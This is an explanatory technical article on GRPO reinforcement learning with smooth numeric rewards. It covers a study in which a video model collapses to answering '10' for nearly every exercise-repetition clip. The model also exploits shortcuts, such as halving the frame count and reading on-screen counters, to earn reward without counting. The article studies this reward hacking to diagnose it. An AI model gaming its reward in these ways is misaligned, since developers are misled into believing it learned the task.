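# Degenerate policies under smooth numeric rewards in group-relative policy optimisation

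## What are group-relative policy optimisation and smooth numeric rewards?

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training language models. The model produces several answers to each prompt, a scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Developers now apply GRPO to models that output a number, such as the size of a crowd in a photograph, the age of a face or the quality of an image. For these tasks they often use a smooth numeric reward, which falls gradually as the predicted number moves away from the correct one (the label), so a prediction close to the label earns almost the full reward.

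Such a reward can rise during training while the model drifts toward giving the same common number for every input. A model in that state has a degenerate policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the way a model chooses its outputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) documented the clearest case in *Your VLM is not good at counting pushups*. They trained a video model to count exercise repetitions, and some versions answered "10" for almost every video.

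### How a model writes a number

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and a number is a short run of them. The probability that the model answers 125 is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, write this as

p(y | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × p(t_K | x, t₁ … t_{K−1}),

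where x is the input and t₁ to t_K are the tokens that spell the number y. In practice many models write some reasoning first and put the final number in an agreed place, where a program can find it.

Ordinary supervised training raises the probability of each correct token separately, and its loss treats digits as unrelated categories. If the label is 100, the answers 101 and 200 each have one wrong digit, although 200 is much further off. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by converting the complete number to a value and scoring that value.

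Training then uses the score as a weight, adjusting the model's parameters to make sampled answers with a positive weight more probable and those with a negative weight less probable. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) contains an idealised version of this process, in which each answer's probability changes according to its reward relative to the average. Under that update, a correct answer becomes more likely whenever reward and correctness are positively correlated. Real training differs from this ideal because it uses only a few sampled answers, works token by token, and changes parameters that all prompts share. Making "10" more likely for one video can therefore make it more likely for others.

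### The procedure

Researchers at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper relative of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual algorithm for this kind of training. PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of several answers to the same question instead. It remains in current use for video models, for example in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026). One round goes like this:

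1. Take a prompt and sample a group of G answers from the current model. The DeepSeek team used 64 per question. Work on images and video tends to use fewer, and Li and colleagues used four.
2. Score every answer, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage:

   A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + δ),

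   where δ is a tiny constant that many implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Every token of the answer, reasoning included, receives the same advantage.
5. Update the parameters to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, then go back to step 1 with the new model.

Two mechanisms limit the last step, and the first is clipping. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and let A be its advantage. The objective for that token is the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the objective stops increasing once ρ rises above 1 + ε if the advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if it is negative. With the common setting ε = 0.2, raising a token's probability by more than a fifth in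 one round does not increase the objective further.

The second way to limit how far the model drifts is an optional penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and a reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, and the DeepSeek team set it to 0.04.

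*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. It also raises the upper clipping limit, to 0.28 in the team's own runs, while keeping the lower one at 0.2. A symmetric limit of ε = 0.2 holds back unlikely tokens, because a token with probability 0.01 can reach only 0.012, while one at 0.9 has no effective ceiling. DAPO also gives every token equal weight in the update, however long its answer, and treats answers that run past the length limit less harshly. Finally, its dynamic sampling discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new prompts to replace them. Later work, such as *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), builds on the method.

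### One group under two rewards

Suppose a video shows 20 squats and the model's four answers are 10, 16, 18 and 25. The exact-match reward gives 1 to an answer that equals the label and 0 to any other. The linear percentage reward gives max(0, 1 − |prediction − label| / label).

| Answer | Exact-match reward | Advantage | Linear percentage reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.61 |
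| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | +0.42 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | +1.10 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.08 |

Under exact match, all four answers get a reward of 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. The update has no direction, even though 18 was a much better attempt than 10. Under the linear percentage reward, the mean is 0.7375 and the standard deviation is about 0.147. The answer 18 scores above the mean and 10 scores below it, so training makes 18 more likely and 10 less likely.

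The first outcome is a zero-variance group, which gives no learning signal because all its answers earn the same reward. Four correct answers would have had the same effect as four wrong ones. A drift penalty, if there is one, still acts on such a group. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by the spread of their rewards. They found that the effect of the regularising terms (a drift penalty and a bonus for varied output) stayed about the same size, while the effect of the task reward shrank along with the spread.

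Exact match does produce a signal if one answer is correct. If the 25 were a 20, the correct answer would get an advantage of +1.73 and the other three would get −0.58 each, so 18 and 10 would count as equally bad.

With a right-or-wrong reward, if the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, all G answers in a group receive the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At p = 0.05, that is 81% for groups of four and under 4% for groups of 64. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four while training a model on school mathematics problems, and 69% had zero reward variance, mostly because every answer was wrong. The exact figure is weak evidence because it comes from a single run, but the effect on accuracy appeared across seven runs. Standard group-mean training raised test accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4% with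 groups of four, but to 81.7% with groups of eight.

When a weak model counts in long videos or scores images, it may almost never hit the label exactly. *Q-Ponder* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) abandons all-or-nothing rewards for image quality on the grounds that a model that keeps receiving zero reward can get stuck and stop improving. Li and colleagues chose the linear percentage reward for their video counter for the same reason.

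### The common rewards

One intermediate design is a threshold reward, which gives 1 for any answer within a set distance of the label, as in *Q-Insight* (2025), a system for scoring image quality. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CrowdVLM-R1*, objected to a version that accepts any error below 50%, because it rewards estimates of 260, 500 and 740 equally for a crowd of 500. They kept the cut-off but made the reward within it increase as the estimate approaches the true count. Li and colleagues also tried a stepped reward, which has a few fixed levels.

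Fully smooth rewards use the size of the error directly. Chen and colleagues use the negative squared error as the reward. Du, Song and Li (2026) report that variants of absolute error are common in earlier GRPO work on numeric prediction. Their paper, *Injecting Distributional Awareness into MLLMs via Reinforcement Learning for Deep Imbalanced Regression*, studies predicting ages and film ratings from images. *Q-Ponder* uses an exponential decay, and so does *SOLE-R1* (2026), in which a model estimates a robot's progress on its task.

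In the table, ŷ is the prediction and y the label. The last two columns give the reward for answering 18 or 10 when the label is 20.

| Reward | Formula | 18 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if ŷ = y, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold (50%) | 1 if \|ŷ − y\| / y < 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stepped | 1 if exact, 0.5 if off by one, 0.2 if off by two, otherwise −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Sloped with cut-off | 1.5 − \|ŷ − y\| / y if \|ŷ − y\| / y < 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
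| Linear percentage | max(0, 1 − \|ŷ − y\| / y) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Exponential (α = 10) | exp(−\|ŷ − y\| / α) | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Negative absolute error | −\|ŷ − y\| | −2 | −10 |
| Negative squared error | −(ŷ − y)² | −4 | −100 |

Some of these rewards differ less than they appear to. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive factor, leaves the advantages unchanged (δ aside). For a single prompt, the linear percentage reward is the negative absolute error divided by the label, plus 1, so the two give the same advantages as long as no answer exceeds twice the label. Squared error does change the advantages. In the squat example, it lowers the advantage of 18 from 1.10 to 0.86 and raises that of 25 from 0.08 to 0.30, because the large error at 10 now dominates the spread.

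The word "smooth" can also mislead, because GRPO never differentiates the reward and a kink in the curve does no harm. Smooth rewards help because different answers tend to earn different rewards. But if the label is 6 and the model answers 12, 14, 15 and 20, the linear percentage reward is 0 for all four, and the group has zero variance again.

Every reward in the table is pointwise, meaning it depends only on one prediction and its label, not on the model's answers for other inputs.

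### What counts as a degenerate policy

A degenerate policy is a trained model whose answers hardly depend on the input and are mostly one or a few common values. It is easy to confuse with two other training problems.

A degenerate policy is easily confused with a stalled gradient, partly because Nie and colleagues call a zero-variance group a "degenerate group". Their term describes one group at one training step. A model can stall while its answers still follow the input. If it answers 18 for 20 squats and 41 for 45, exact match gives it nothing to learn from, even though its answers carry plenty of information about the true counts. A stall also leaves the model roughly where it was, whereas a smooth reward can move a model into a degenerate policy through updates that look healthy. A degenerate policy can then stall the gradient too, because once all four sampled answers are "10", any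 pointwise reward gives them the same score.

The other is loss of variety among answers to a single prompt. The DAPO team saw this in early runs, where the answers in some groups became nearly identical, and called it entropy collapse (entropy being a measure of how spread out a distribution is). It worried them because a model that always gives the same answer has stopped exploring. But variety within a prompt and dependence on the prompt are separate quantities, and the *RAGEN-2* study splits them with a standard identity:

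H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

Here X is the input and Z is the output. H(Z) is the total variety of outputs across all inputs, and H(Z | X) is the variety that remains when the input is fixed. The mutual information, I(X; Z), is how much can be inferred about the input from the output. The study applies these measures to the reasoning that AI agents write, but they work just as well for a final number.

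Suppose a model must count the squats in two videos, one showing 8 and the other 23. If it always answers 8 to the first and 23 to the second, it counts perfectly, though its answers to each prompt never vary. If it answers 9, 10 or 11 at random to both, its answers vary but don't depend on the video, and anyone monitoring only the entropy within each prompt would think the model healthy. If it always answers 10 to both, its answers neither vary nor depend on the video, which Wang and colleagues describe as "fully degenerate". The policy of answering 9, 10 or 11 at random is also degenerate as defined here, because its answers ignore the video and cluster on a few common values. A policy can be degenerate even when its wording varies, since a model can write different reasoning for every video and still end each one with 10.

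Du and colleagues show a milder form of degeneracy in models that had only supervised training. The models' predictions shifted toward the part of the label range with many examples, but did not settle on one number. The researchers argue that pointwise rewards under GRPO preserve this tendency.

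## What happened when a video model was rewarded for counting exercise repetitions?

Li and colleagues tested whether vision-language models can count movements in a video, and saw the collapse while training one to count better. They built a test set, PushupBench, by cutting 34 YouTube workout videos into 446 clips. The clips average 37 seconds and show 11 fitness instructors doing 375 different exercises. Two of the researchers counted the repetitions. For 27 clips where it is unclear what makes a full repetition, they accept more than one answer.

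The trained model was Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, an open four-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Before training, it counted 8.2% of the clips exactly right and had an R² of −0.34. R², the coefficient of determination, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average label, so a negative value is worse than always predicting the average. The task was hard but feasible, since the best commercial model in the April 2026 paper, Gemini 3 Flash, got 42.1% exactly right and had an R² of 0.82.

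The untrained model already leaned toward answering 10 before it received any reward for counting, though Li and colleagues overstate this a little when they describe it as collapsed onto answers around 10 whatever the video. Always answering 10 would have scored 9.9% with an R² of −0.21, better than the model on both measures, so a fair number of its answers must have been other numbers, mostly wrong ones.

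### The training set-up

The researchers trained the model with DAPO, sampling four answers per video. DAPO has no drift penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the model close to its starting behaviour.

Their list of DAPO's changes to GRPO leaves out dynamic sampling, which replaces groups that give no learning signal. This may matter because dynamic sampling brought the largest single improvement in the mathematics experiments of *DAPO*, from 42 to 50 points on a competition test. If the counting runs lacked it, they would not have replaced a video for which the model answered "10" four times.

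### Two earlier shortcuts

Collapse was the third way the model earned reward without counting. In their first experiments, the researchers showed it exactly two frames per repetition, the minimum needed in theory to detect a cycle. Training reward rose steadily while benchmark scores stayed flat, because the model had learned to answer with half the number of frames. The researchers removed this clue by sampling every video at five frames per second, regardless of its repetition count.

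The second shortcut was to read counters and timers on the screen. The researchers searched 23,040 answers from an early run for phrases such as "counter shows" and found them in 3.4%. The share was 1.3% for clips with up to five repetitions and 29.4% for clips with more than 50. This search misses any answer that uses the counter without mentioning it.

Answers that did not mention on-screen text were correct 31% of the time on clips with up to five repetitions, 9% on clips with six to ten, and less than 1% on clips with 11 to 15. On clips with more than 15, the published percentages imply about 85 correct answers, roughly 75 of which mentioned on-screen text. Li and colleagues conclude that nearly all the non-zero reward at high counts came from reading this text. That is true of an exact-match reward, but under the linear percentage reward, answering 10 for a clip with 20 repetitions earns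 0.5 without any reading or counting.

The researchers removed 105 training videos with visible clues and edited the overlays out of the benchmark videos. They also dropped every training clip with fewer than six repetitions, partly because the model already did reasonably well on those.

That last filter also removed every clip on which answering 10 earned nothing, a side effect the paper does not discuss. Under the linear percentage reward, an answer of 10 scores exactly 0 when the label is 5 or lower. Clips with such labels had supplied 41% of the answers in the early run.

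### The collapse

After these filters, 968 training clips remained, and the most common label was 10, which 10.6% of them had. During fine-tuning, the researchers saw checkpoints (saved copies of the model) that answered "10" for 99% of samples and scored 11% exact match. Always answering "10" would get about the same score on either the training clips or the benchmark. The untrained model scored 8.2%, so anyone tracking only exact match would have concluded that the model had improved.

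The researchers calculated that always answering 10 on the 968 clips would give an average reward of 0.651 under the linear percentage reward, 0.106 under exact match and 0.021 under the stepped reward. A perfect counter would get 1 under all three. Their published label counts reproduce the exact-match and stepped figures and are consistent with the linear one.

Their written explanation is less accurate. They note that answering 10 earns more than 0.3 on any label from 6 to 15, and put about 40% of training samples in that range. The label counts in their appendix give 661 of 968, or 68%. The 40% probably comes from the early run, in which 9,236 of the 23,040 answers were for such clips. Without the clips of fewer than six repetitions, the early run's share is also 68%. If its mix of labels was typical, always answering 10 would have earned an average reward of a little under 0.4 before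 the researchers filtered out those clips, compared with 0.651 afterward. The incentive to answer 10 was therefore stronger than their explanation suggests, and their filtering had probably increased it.

### Three rewards on the same data

Li and colleagues then compared the exact-match, linear percentage and stepped rewards over 180 training steps on the 968 clips. They tracked R² on PushupBench, how often the model answered "10", and the usual training diagnostics. The linear percentage reward led to an early collapse, as would be expected from the high score it gives for always answering 10. However, it also reached the highest R² of the three.

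The researchers' explanation is that a smooth reward still allows learning while the collapse is only partial. This is plausible because different wrong answers in a group can earn different rewards. Suppose a clip shows 30 repetitions and the four answers are 10, 10, 10 and 14. The linear percentage reward gives 0.33 to each 10 and 0.47 to the 14, so training makes 14 more likely. Exact match gives all four answers 0 and the stepped reward gives all four −0.3, so neither produces a training signal. Even if a model answers 10 to every video with probability 0.99, about one in 25 groups of four still contains another answer.

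So in this comparison, the reward that gave a constant policy the highest score was also the one that could most easily lead training away from that policy. The paper mentions no repeat runs, and a ranking of three rewards from one run each could change with another random seed.

### The repair

After submitting the paper, the researchers made two changes to the training data. First, they removed all 540 clips from OVR-Kinetics. OVR-Kinetics is part of a larger collection from *OVR* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2024), which annotated repeated actions of every kind in more than 72,000 videos. Many of the movements in OVR-Kinetics are too fast for five frames per second. The 540 clips averaged 3.3 frames per repetition, and 46.4% had fewer than three. The other two sources, the public dataset RepCount and the researchers' own workout clips, averaged 11.0 and 16.3. Second, the researchers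 removed the 37 remaining clips labelled 10.

That left 391 clips. The reward stayed the same. Training ran for 144 steps, and the researchers tested the checkpoint from step 96, where the reward had levelled off. They ran the benchmark on no other checkpoint from that run, so they could not have chosen this one for its benchmark score.

| Model | Training clips | Exact match | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
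| Untrained | none | 8.2% | −0.34 |
| Trained on the first set | 968 | 5.9% | 0.23 |
| Trained on the reduced set | 391 | 14.5% | 0.38 |

The average error also fell, from 8.9 repetitions in the untrained model to 5.7 in the final one.

The middle row deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because most of the rise in R² came before the data was cleaned, when all the label-10 clips were still included. Exact match fell at the same time, as expected if the model stopped giving the most common label, 10, and began to spread its answers. It would then lose some lucky matches on 10 but get closer on the other clips. If this was the linear percentage run from the comparison, as it appears to be, the model recovered from its early collapse without any data cleaning. The cleaning then improved the result further.

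### What made the difference?

In their discussion of the collapse, Li and colleagues write that "reward shaping mitigated this", but in the section on training they blame the instability mainly on data quality and explicitly not on reward design. The second explanation fits the final step better, because they changed only the clips and kept the linear percentage reward, which they had identified as the most vulnerable. Reward shaping could still explain part of the earlier rise from −0.34 to 0.23, since the smooth reward did best in the comparison.

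The data account combines several explanations, because no run made only one of the two changes. Removing OVR-Kinetics alone would have left 428 clips and reduced the share labelled 10 only slightly, from 10.6% to 8.6%. But it also removed movements the model could not see properly, and it changed the spread of labels. Before filtering, the OVR clips averaged 11.2 repetitions with a standard deviation of 7.1, and the RepCount clips averaged 14.8 with a standard deviation of 14.8. A wider spread makes any single answer less likely to score well. Removing OVR-Kinetics also brought the training clips closer in length to the test clips, since the OVR videos lasted about 7.5 seconds and the RepCount videos about 30, compared with 37 for PushupBench. Any of these effects could have raised R², with or without the removal of label 10.

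Some independent evidence supports the frame-rate explanation. When the researchers cut Gemini 3 Flash from five frames per second to one, its exact match on PushupBench fell from 42.1% to 17.4%. This was a different model, and they changed the frame rate only at test time, so the result shows that sparse frames make counting harder, but not that sparse frames in training cause a collapse.

The model's original leaning toward 10 makes the result harder to interpret. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) tested video models that had no special training in counting, on clips with 1 to 20 repetitions. The answers clustered on a few numbers, with 10 alone making up 13.7%. This is far below 99%, but it means that a group of sampled answers is likely to contain a 10 that can be reinforced from the first step of training. In the PushupBench data, 10 was also the most common label, so the experiment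 cannot distinguish a model that learned which label was common from one whose existing tendency grew stronger.

Khoshnoodi and Bargal also trained a linear classifier to predict the count from the models' internal state. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger relative of the model in the PushupBench study, the classifier was off by 3.05 repetitions on average, while the model's answers were off by 7.88. The internal state therefore contained much information about the count that the answers did not reflect. If the same holds for the smaller model, reinforcement learning may have needed only to improve how the model turned that information into a number, which would help explain how 391 clips could be enough.

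### Did the final model count?

Li and colleagues take the R² of 0.38 as a sign of genuine counting. It does show that the answers followed the labels to some extent, so the model was not giving a constant answer, but it could still have used a cruder cue than counting. In the RepProbe clips, a straight-line prediction from clip length alone gives an R² of 0.39, or 0.30 when every count is equally common. Length may track the count more closely there than in PushupBench, because each RepProbe clip consists of a set number of complete repetitions. Li and colleagues also capped the input at 112 frames, and nearly every PushupBench clip is long enough to reach that cap, so the number of frames indicates almost nothing about length. The model would have to infer the length, or the tempo of the exercise, some other way. Gemini 3 Flash kept an R² of 0.61 at one frame per second, a rate at which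 it often cannot have seen each repetition separately. This also suggests that a model can get a respectable R² by estimating.

Other tests give better evidence that the model learned something about time from the training. The final model improved by 2.45 points on MVBench and 2.75 on TVBench, two general tests of video understanding where habitually answering "10" does not help. Within TVBench, its score rose by 7.7 points on counting actions but fell by 17.6 on counting objects. This pattern is consistent with the model attending more to change over time, although these results again come from a single trained model.

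The untrained model's baseline score is also uncertain. In *feat*, a proposal to add PushupBench to a public evaluation toolkit, anonymous-atom (2026) ran the same model on a version with 227 clips. It scored 11.89% exact match with an R² of −0.09, compared with 8.2% and −0.34 in the paper. The clips differ, so neither result refutes the other, but a gain in R² measured from −0.09 would look much smaller.

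It is unknown how closely repeated training runs would agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that it takes 16 runs to establish a 5-point gain when runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 5 points. By the same rule, it would take five or six runs to establish the rise from 5.9% to 14.5% between the two training sets. Some pipelines vary less, and three nearly identical runs in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which trained AI agents, agreed to within about 2 points. If runs varied that little here, the 8.6-point rise would be secure.

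Collapse may vary more from run to run than ordinary scores do. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one study, a language model judged answers to mathematics problems, and five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. If collapse in counting depends on chance to a similar degree, one good run on the reduced data is weak evidence that the reduction prevented it.

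Li and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only the Qwen3-VL family. Other families can respond very differently to the same flawed reward. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment, in which researchers reversed the rewards for a share of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test with 40% of rewards reversed, whereas Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed.

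## Why can one constant answer be the best available?

A model that takes no information from its input can still earn more with some answers than with others. Suppose it gives the answer c with probability q(c), whatever the video shows. Let R(c) be the average of the reward r(c, y) over all the labels y in the training set. The model's expected reward is then

Σ q(c) × R(c).

The expected reward of a model that ignores its input is a weighted average of the values R(c), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Such a model therefore does best by always giving the answer with the highest R(c). This answer, the best constant, depends on both the labels and the reward.

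Statisticians have already solved this problem for forecasts. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) starts from a scoring function, which assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. The best forecast is the number with the lowest expected penalty, given what the forecaster knows. A pointwise reward is a scoring function with the sign reversed, and a model that ignores its input is like a forecaster who knows only how common each outcome is. Gneiting's results therefore apply to constant answers.

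### The best constant for each reward

Under exact match, R(c) is the share of labels equal to c, so the best constant is the mode, the most common label. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) note in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that, for counts, this all-or-nothing score is essentially the only one for which the mode is always the best constant. So for any smooth reward, some sets of labels have a best constant other than the mode.

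Under absolute error, raising c by a small step increases the error by that step for every label at or below c and reduces it by the same amount for every label above c. The total error therefore falls as long as more than half of the labels are above c, so the best constant is the median.

For squared error, the average over the labels splits into two parts:

average of (c − y)² = (c − ȳ)² + Var(y),

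where ȳ is the mean label and Var(y) is the variance of the labels. The choice of c affects only the first part, which is zero when c = ȳ. The best constant is the mean.

The linear percentage reward is 1 − |c − y| / y, apart from its floor at 0. It divides each absolute error by y, so the argument about small steps still works if each label has a weight of 1/y. The best constant is then the weighted median, the point where the weights on either side balance. Gneiting derives this from a general theorem about weighted scores. De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016), in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models*, show that for whole models too, minimising percentage error is the same as minimising weighted absolute error. Small labels have the most influence, since a label of 6 has four times the weight of a label of 24. Percentage error therefore favours low answers, and Gneiting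 advises businesses that use it to reconsider.

### Five labels, four best constants

For example, a training set of five videos might have the labels 6, 7, 10, 24 and 24. The mode is 24, the median is 10 and the mean is 14.2. For the weighted median, the weights are 0.167, 0.143, 0.100, 0.042 and 0.042, which add up to 0.493. The label 6 has less than half of that total, but 6 and 7 together have more than half, so the weighted median is 7.

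The table gives the average reward for always answering each of these numbers. The highest value in each column is on the diagonal.

| Constant answer | Exact match | Negative absolute error | Negative squared error | Linear percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.40 | −9.80 | −161.8 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.20 | −7.00 | −83.4 | 0.55 |
| 14.2 | 0 | −7.84 | −65.8 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.20 | −7.60 | −117.6 | 0.62 |

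The best constant answer can be far from the most common label. Two of the five videos have the label 24, yet under the linear percentage reward a model gets a much higher reward by always answering 7. The best constant may also not match any label. Under squared error it is 14.2, or 14 if the model must give a whole number, and none of the videos shows 14 repetitions.

Gneiting's rule applies to percentage error without a floor. The floor matters when an answer is more than twice the label, because the reward then stops falling. It doesn't affect the result for the five labels above, but it can for others. With only the labels 10, 24 and 24, the weighted median is 10, which gets an average reward of 0.61. Always answering 24 gets 0.67, because the floor limits the penalty on the video labelled 10.

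Gneiting showed that the best constant for a threshold reward is the midpoint of the interval, of the permitted width, that contains the most labels. If a model gets full reward for any answer within two of the label, the best constant for the five labels is 8, which is within two of 6, 7 and 10. The exponential reward, exp(−|c − y| / α), lies between exact match and absolute error. When α is small, near misses earn almost nothing, so the best constant is the mode. When α is large, the reward is almost linear in the absolute error over the range of the labels, so the best constant is the median. For the five labels, the best constant is 24 at α = 2, 7 at α = 10 and 10 at α = 100.

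Sometimes more than one constant is best. De Myttenaere and colleagues give the example of a quantity that is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Every answer from 1 to 2 has the same expected percentage error, 0.4. The average reward then does not determine which constant a model would converge to.

### The best constant in the counting data

Li and colleagues calculated the reward a model would get by always answering 10 on their 968 training clips, but did not work out whether another constant would do better. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, checks this using their published figures.

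The paper gives the number of clips for most labels:

| Label | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 16 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 94 | 54 | 68 | 103 | 77 | 67 | 307 |

The other 198 clips must be labelled 7, 13, 14 or 15. How they divide among these labels is unknown, but the division must fit the published average reward of 0.651 for always answering 10. Under the linear percentage reward, always answering 10 earns more than always answering 11 for every division that fits. It also earns more than always answering 9 unless about 99 or more of the 198 clips are labelled 7. That is unlikely, because Li and colleagues appear to list the most common labels in descending order, ending with the 54 clips labelled 8. If so, no omitted label has more than 54 clips. The floor does not change the result. No label is below 6, so the floor affects only answers above 12, which all earn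 less than 10 does.

So 10 is both the mode and, on any plausible division, the best constant for the linear percentage reward. However, always answering 9 or 11 would earn only slightly less, about 0.64, so the average reward only weakly favours 10 over its neighbours for a model that ignores the video. A more likely reason the model settled on 10 is that it already tended to give that answer before training.

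The small lead also means that the high reward for answering 10 does not come mainly from the clips labelled 10. If the researchers had removed only those 103 clips, always answering 10 would have earned nothing under exact match. Under the linear percentage reward it would still have earned about 0.61, almost the same as 9 or 11. (The 391 clips they finally used have a different mix of labels, which they did not publish in enough detail to repeat the calculation.)

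On PushupBench, too, the best constant depends on the score. Always answering 10 matches the count in 9.9% of the clips, with an average error of 8.5 repetitions. Always answering 17, the rounded mean, matches 2.9%, with an average error of 9.2. But 17 has the better R² (0.00 against −0.21), because R² is based on squared error, which the mean minimises.

### When the input contains some information

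A constant answer is best only when the model can get nothing useful from the input. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that extra information improves the expected score of the ideal forecast unless it leaves the forecast unchanged.

Suppose a model can tell only whether each of the five videos shows fewer than ten repetitions. Under the linear percentage reward, it should answer 6 for the videos labelled 6 and 7, and 24 for the other three. Its average reward rises from 0.62 to 0.77, even though it still cannot count.

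Holzmann and Eulert's exception matters here because a model can learn something about the input that does not change the best answer. For example, one exercise might have clips labelled 9, 10 and 11, and another might have clips labelled 5, 10 and 20. The median is 10 for both, so under absolute error a model that recognises the exercise should still answer 10 every time.

One constant answer can also be best under the linear percentage reward when many clips share one label. In the 968 training clips, the label 10 has about 12% of the total weight, while the labels below 10 and the labels above 10 each have roughly 44% in total. For a clip that looks likely to have a high count, 10 remains the best answer until the labels above 10 have more than half of the weight. A weak clue about the count may therefore leave 10 as the best answer for every clip. Under squared error, any clue that changes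 the expected count also changes the best answer, though perhaps only slightly.

Always answering 10 on the 968 clips earns 0.651, so a model that tries to count earns more only if its average percentage error, with each error capped at 100%, is below about 35%. A model that is off by 40% on average would earn less than the constant answer, even if its estimates rise and fall with the true count.

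Gneiting shows a related problem using simulated prices of a volatile asset. One forecaster, the "statistician", knows how volatile the price currently is and always predicts its true expected value. Another, the "pessimist", always predicts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, but a much higher average squared error, 7.61 against 5.07. The statistician did worse on absolute error because predicting the median, not the mean, minimises its expected value. A forecaster who used the same information to predict the median had an average absolute error of 0.86, lower than both.

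Under percentage error, the pessimist won by a factor of about 18, and even a fully informed forecaster would have done best by always predicting a number barely above zero. This happened because the simulated prices often came very close to zero, where percentage errors become enormous. Repetition counts do not come that close to zero, and the reward's floor limits the penalty from any one clip, so the result is not evidence that a model with good information about a video should give a constant answer.

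### Justified shrinkage and collapse

A good model's answers should often vary less than the labels. Under squared error, the best answer for an input is the average label of all the inputs the model cannot distinguish from it. A model that can only detect whether a video shows fewer than ten repetitions should answer 6.5 for the first two videos and about 19.3 for the other three, although the labels run from 6 to 24.

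The law of total variance describes this exactly:

Var(labels) = Var(best predictions) + average variance that remains within each group of inputs the model cannot tell apart.

For the five videos, this is 65.76 = 39.53 + 26.23. The last term is also the model's average squared error. If the model answered 6 and 24 instead, to match the full range of the labels, that error would rise from 26.23 to 39.4. An uncertain model should therefore move its predictions toward the centre, which is called shrinkage. The less information it has about the input, the more its predictions should shrink, and with no information the best prediction for every input is the mean label.

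Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, apply the same reasoning to a language model's uncertainty about a single input. In their example, a model reads a product review and gives ratings of 1, 3 and 5 probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The answer most likely to be exactly right is 5, but the median, 3, has the lowest expected absolute error. To test this, the researchers sampled 16 ratings for each Amazon review from Google's PaLM-2 models and took the median. Compared with always choosing the most likely next token, this reduced the smallest model's average error from 0.495 to 0.474 stars, but the largest model's only from 0.294 to 0.291. The researchers report that larger models sometimes had less uncertainty for the method to use. *RELISH* (2026) points out that the method takes more computation for each prediction, and *TRACT* (2025) that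 errors can remain high if the model has had only ordinary supervised training.

Pointwise rewards also discourage a model from varying its answers to the same input. If the model in the review example gave each rating with the probability it assigned to that rating being correct, its expected absolute error would be 1.8 stars, compared with 1.4 if it always answered 3. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) object to pointwise squared-error rewards because these rewards can remove variation that reflects real uncertainty. But losing variety within a prompt does not by itself make a policy degenerate.

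Forecasting research has a useful way to separate shrinkage from collapse. A forecast of the mean is calibrated if, among all the cases where the forecast is some number v, the average outcome is also v. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) splits the average penalty into three parts:

penalty = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the penalty the best constant forecast receives. Discrimination measures how much the forecasts, once corrected for miscalibration, reduce that penalty by distinguishing between cases. For squared error, uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, and the discrimination of a calibrated forecast is the variance of its predictions.

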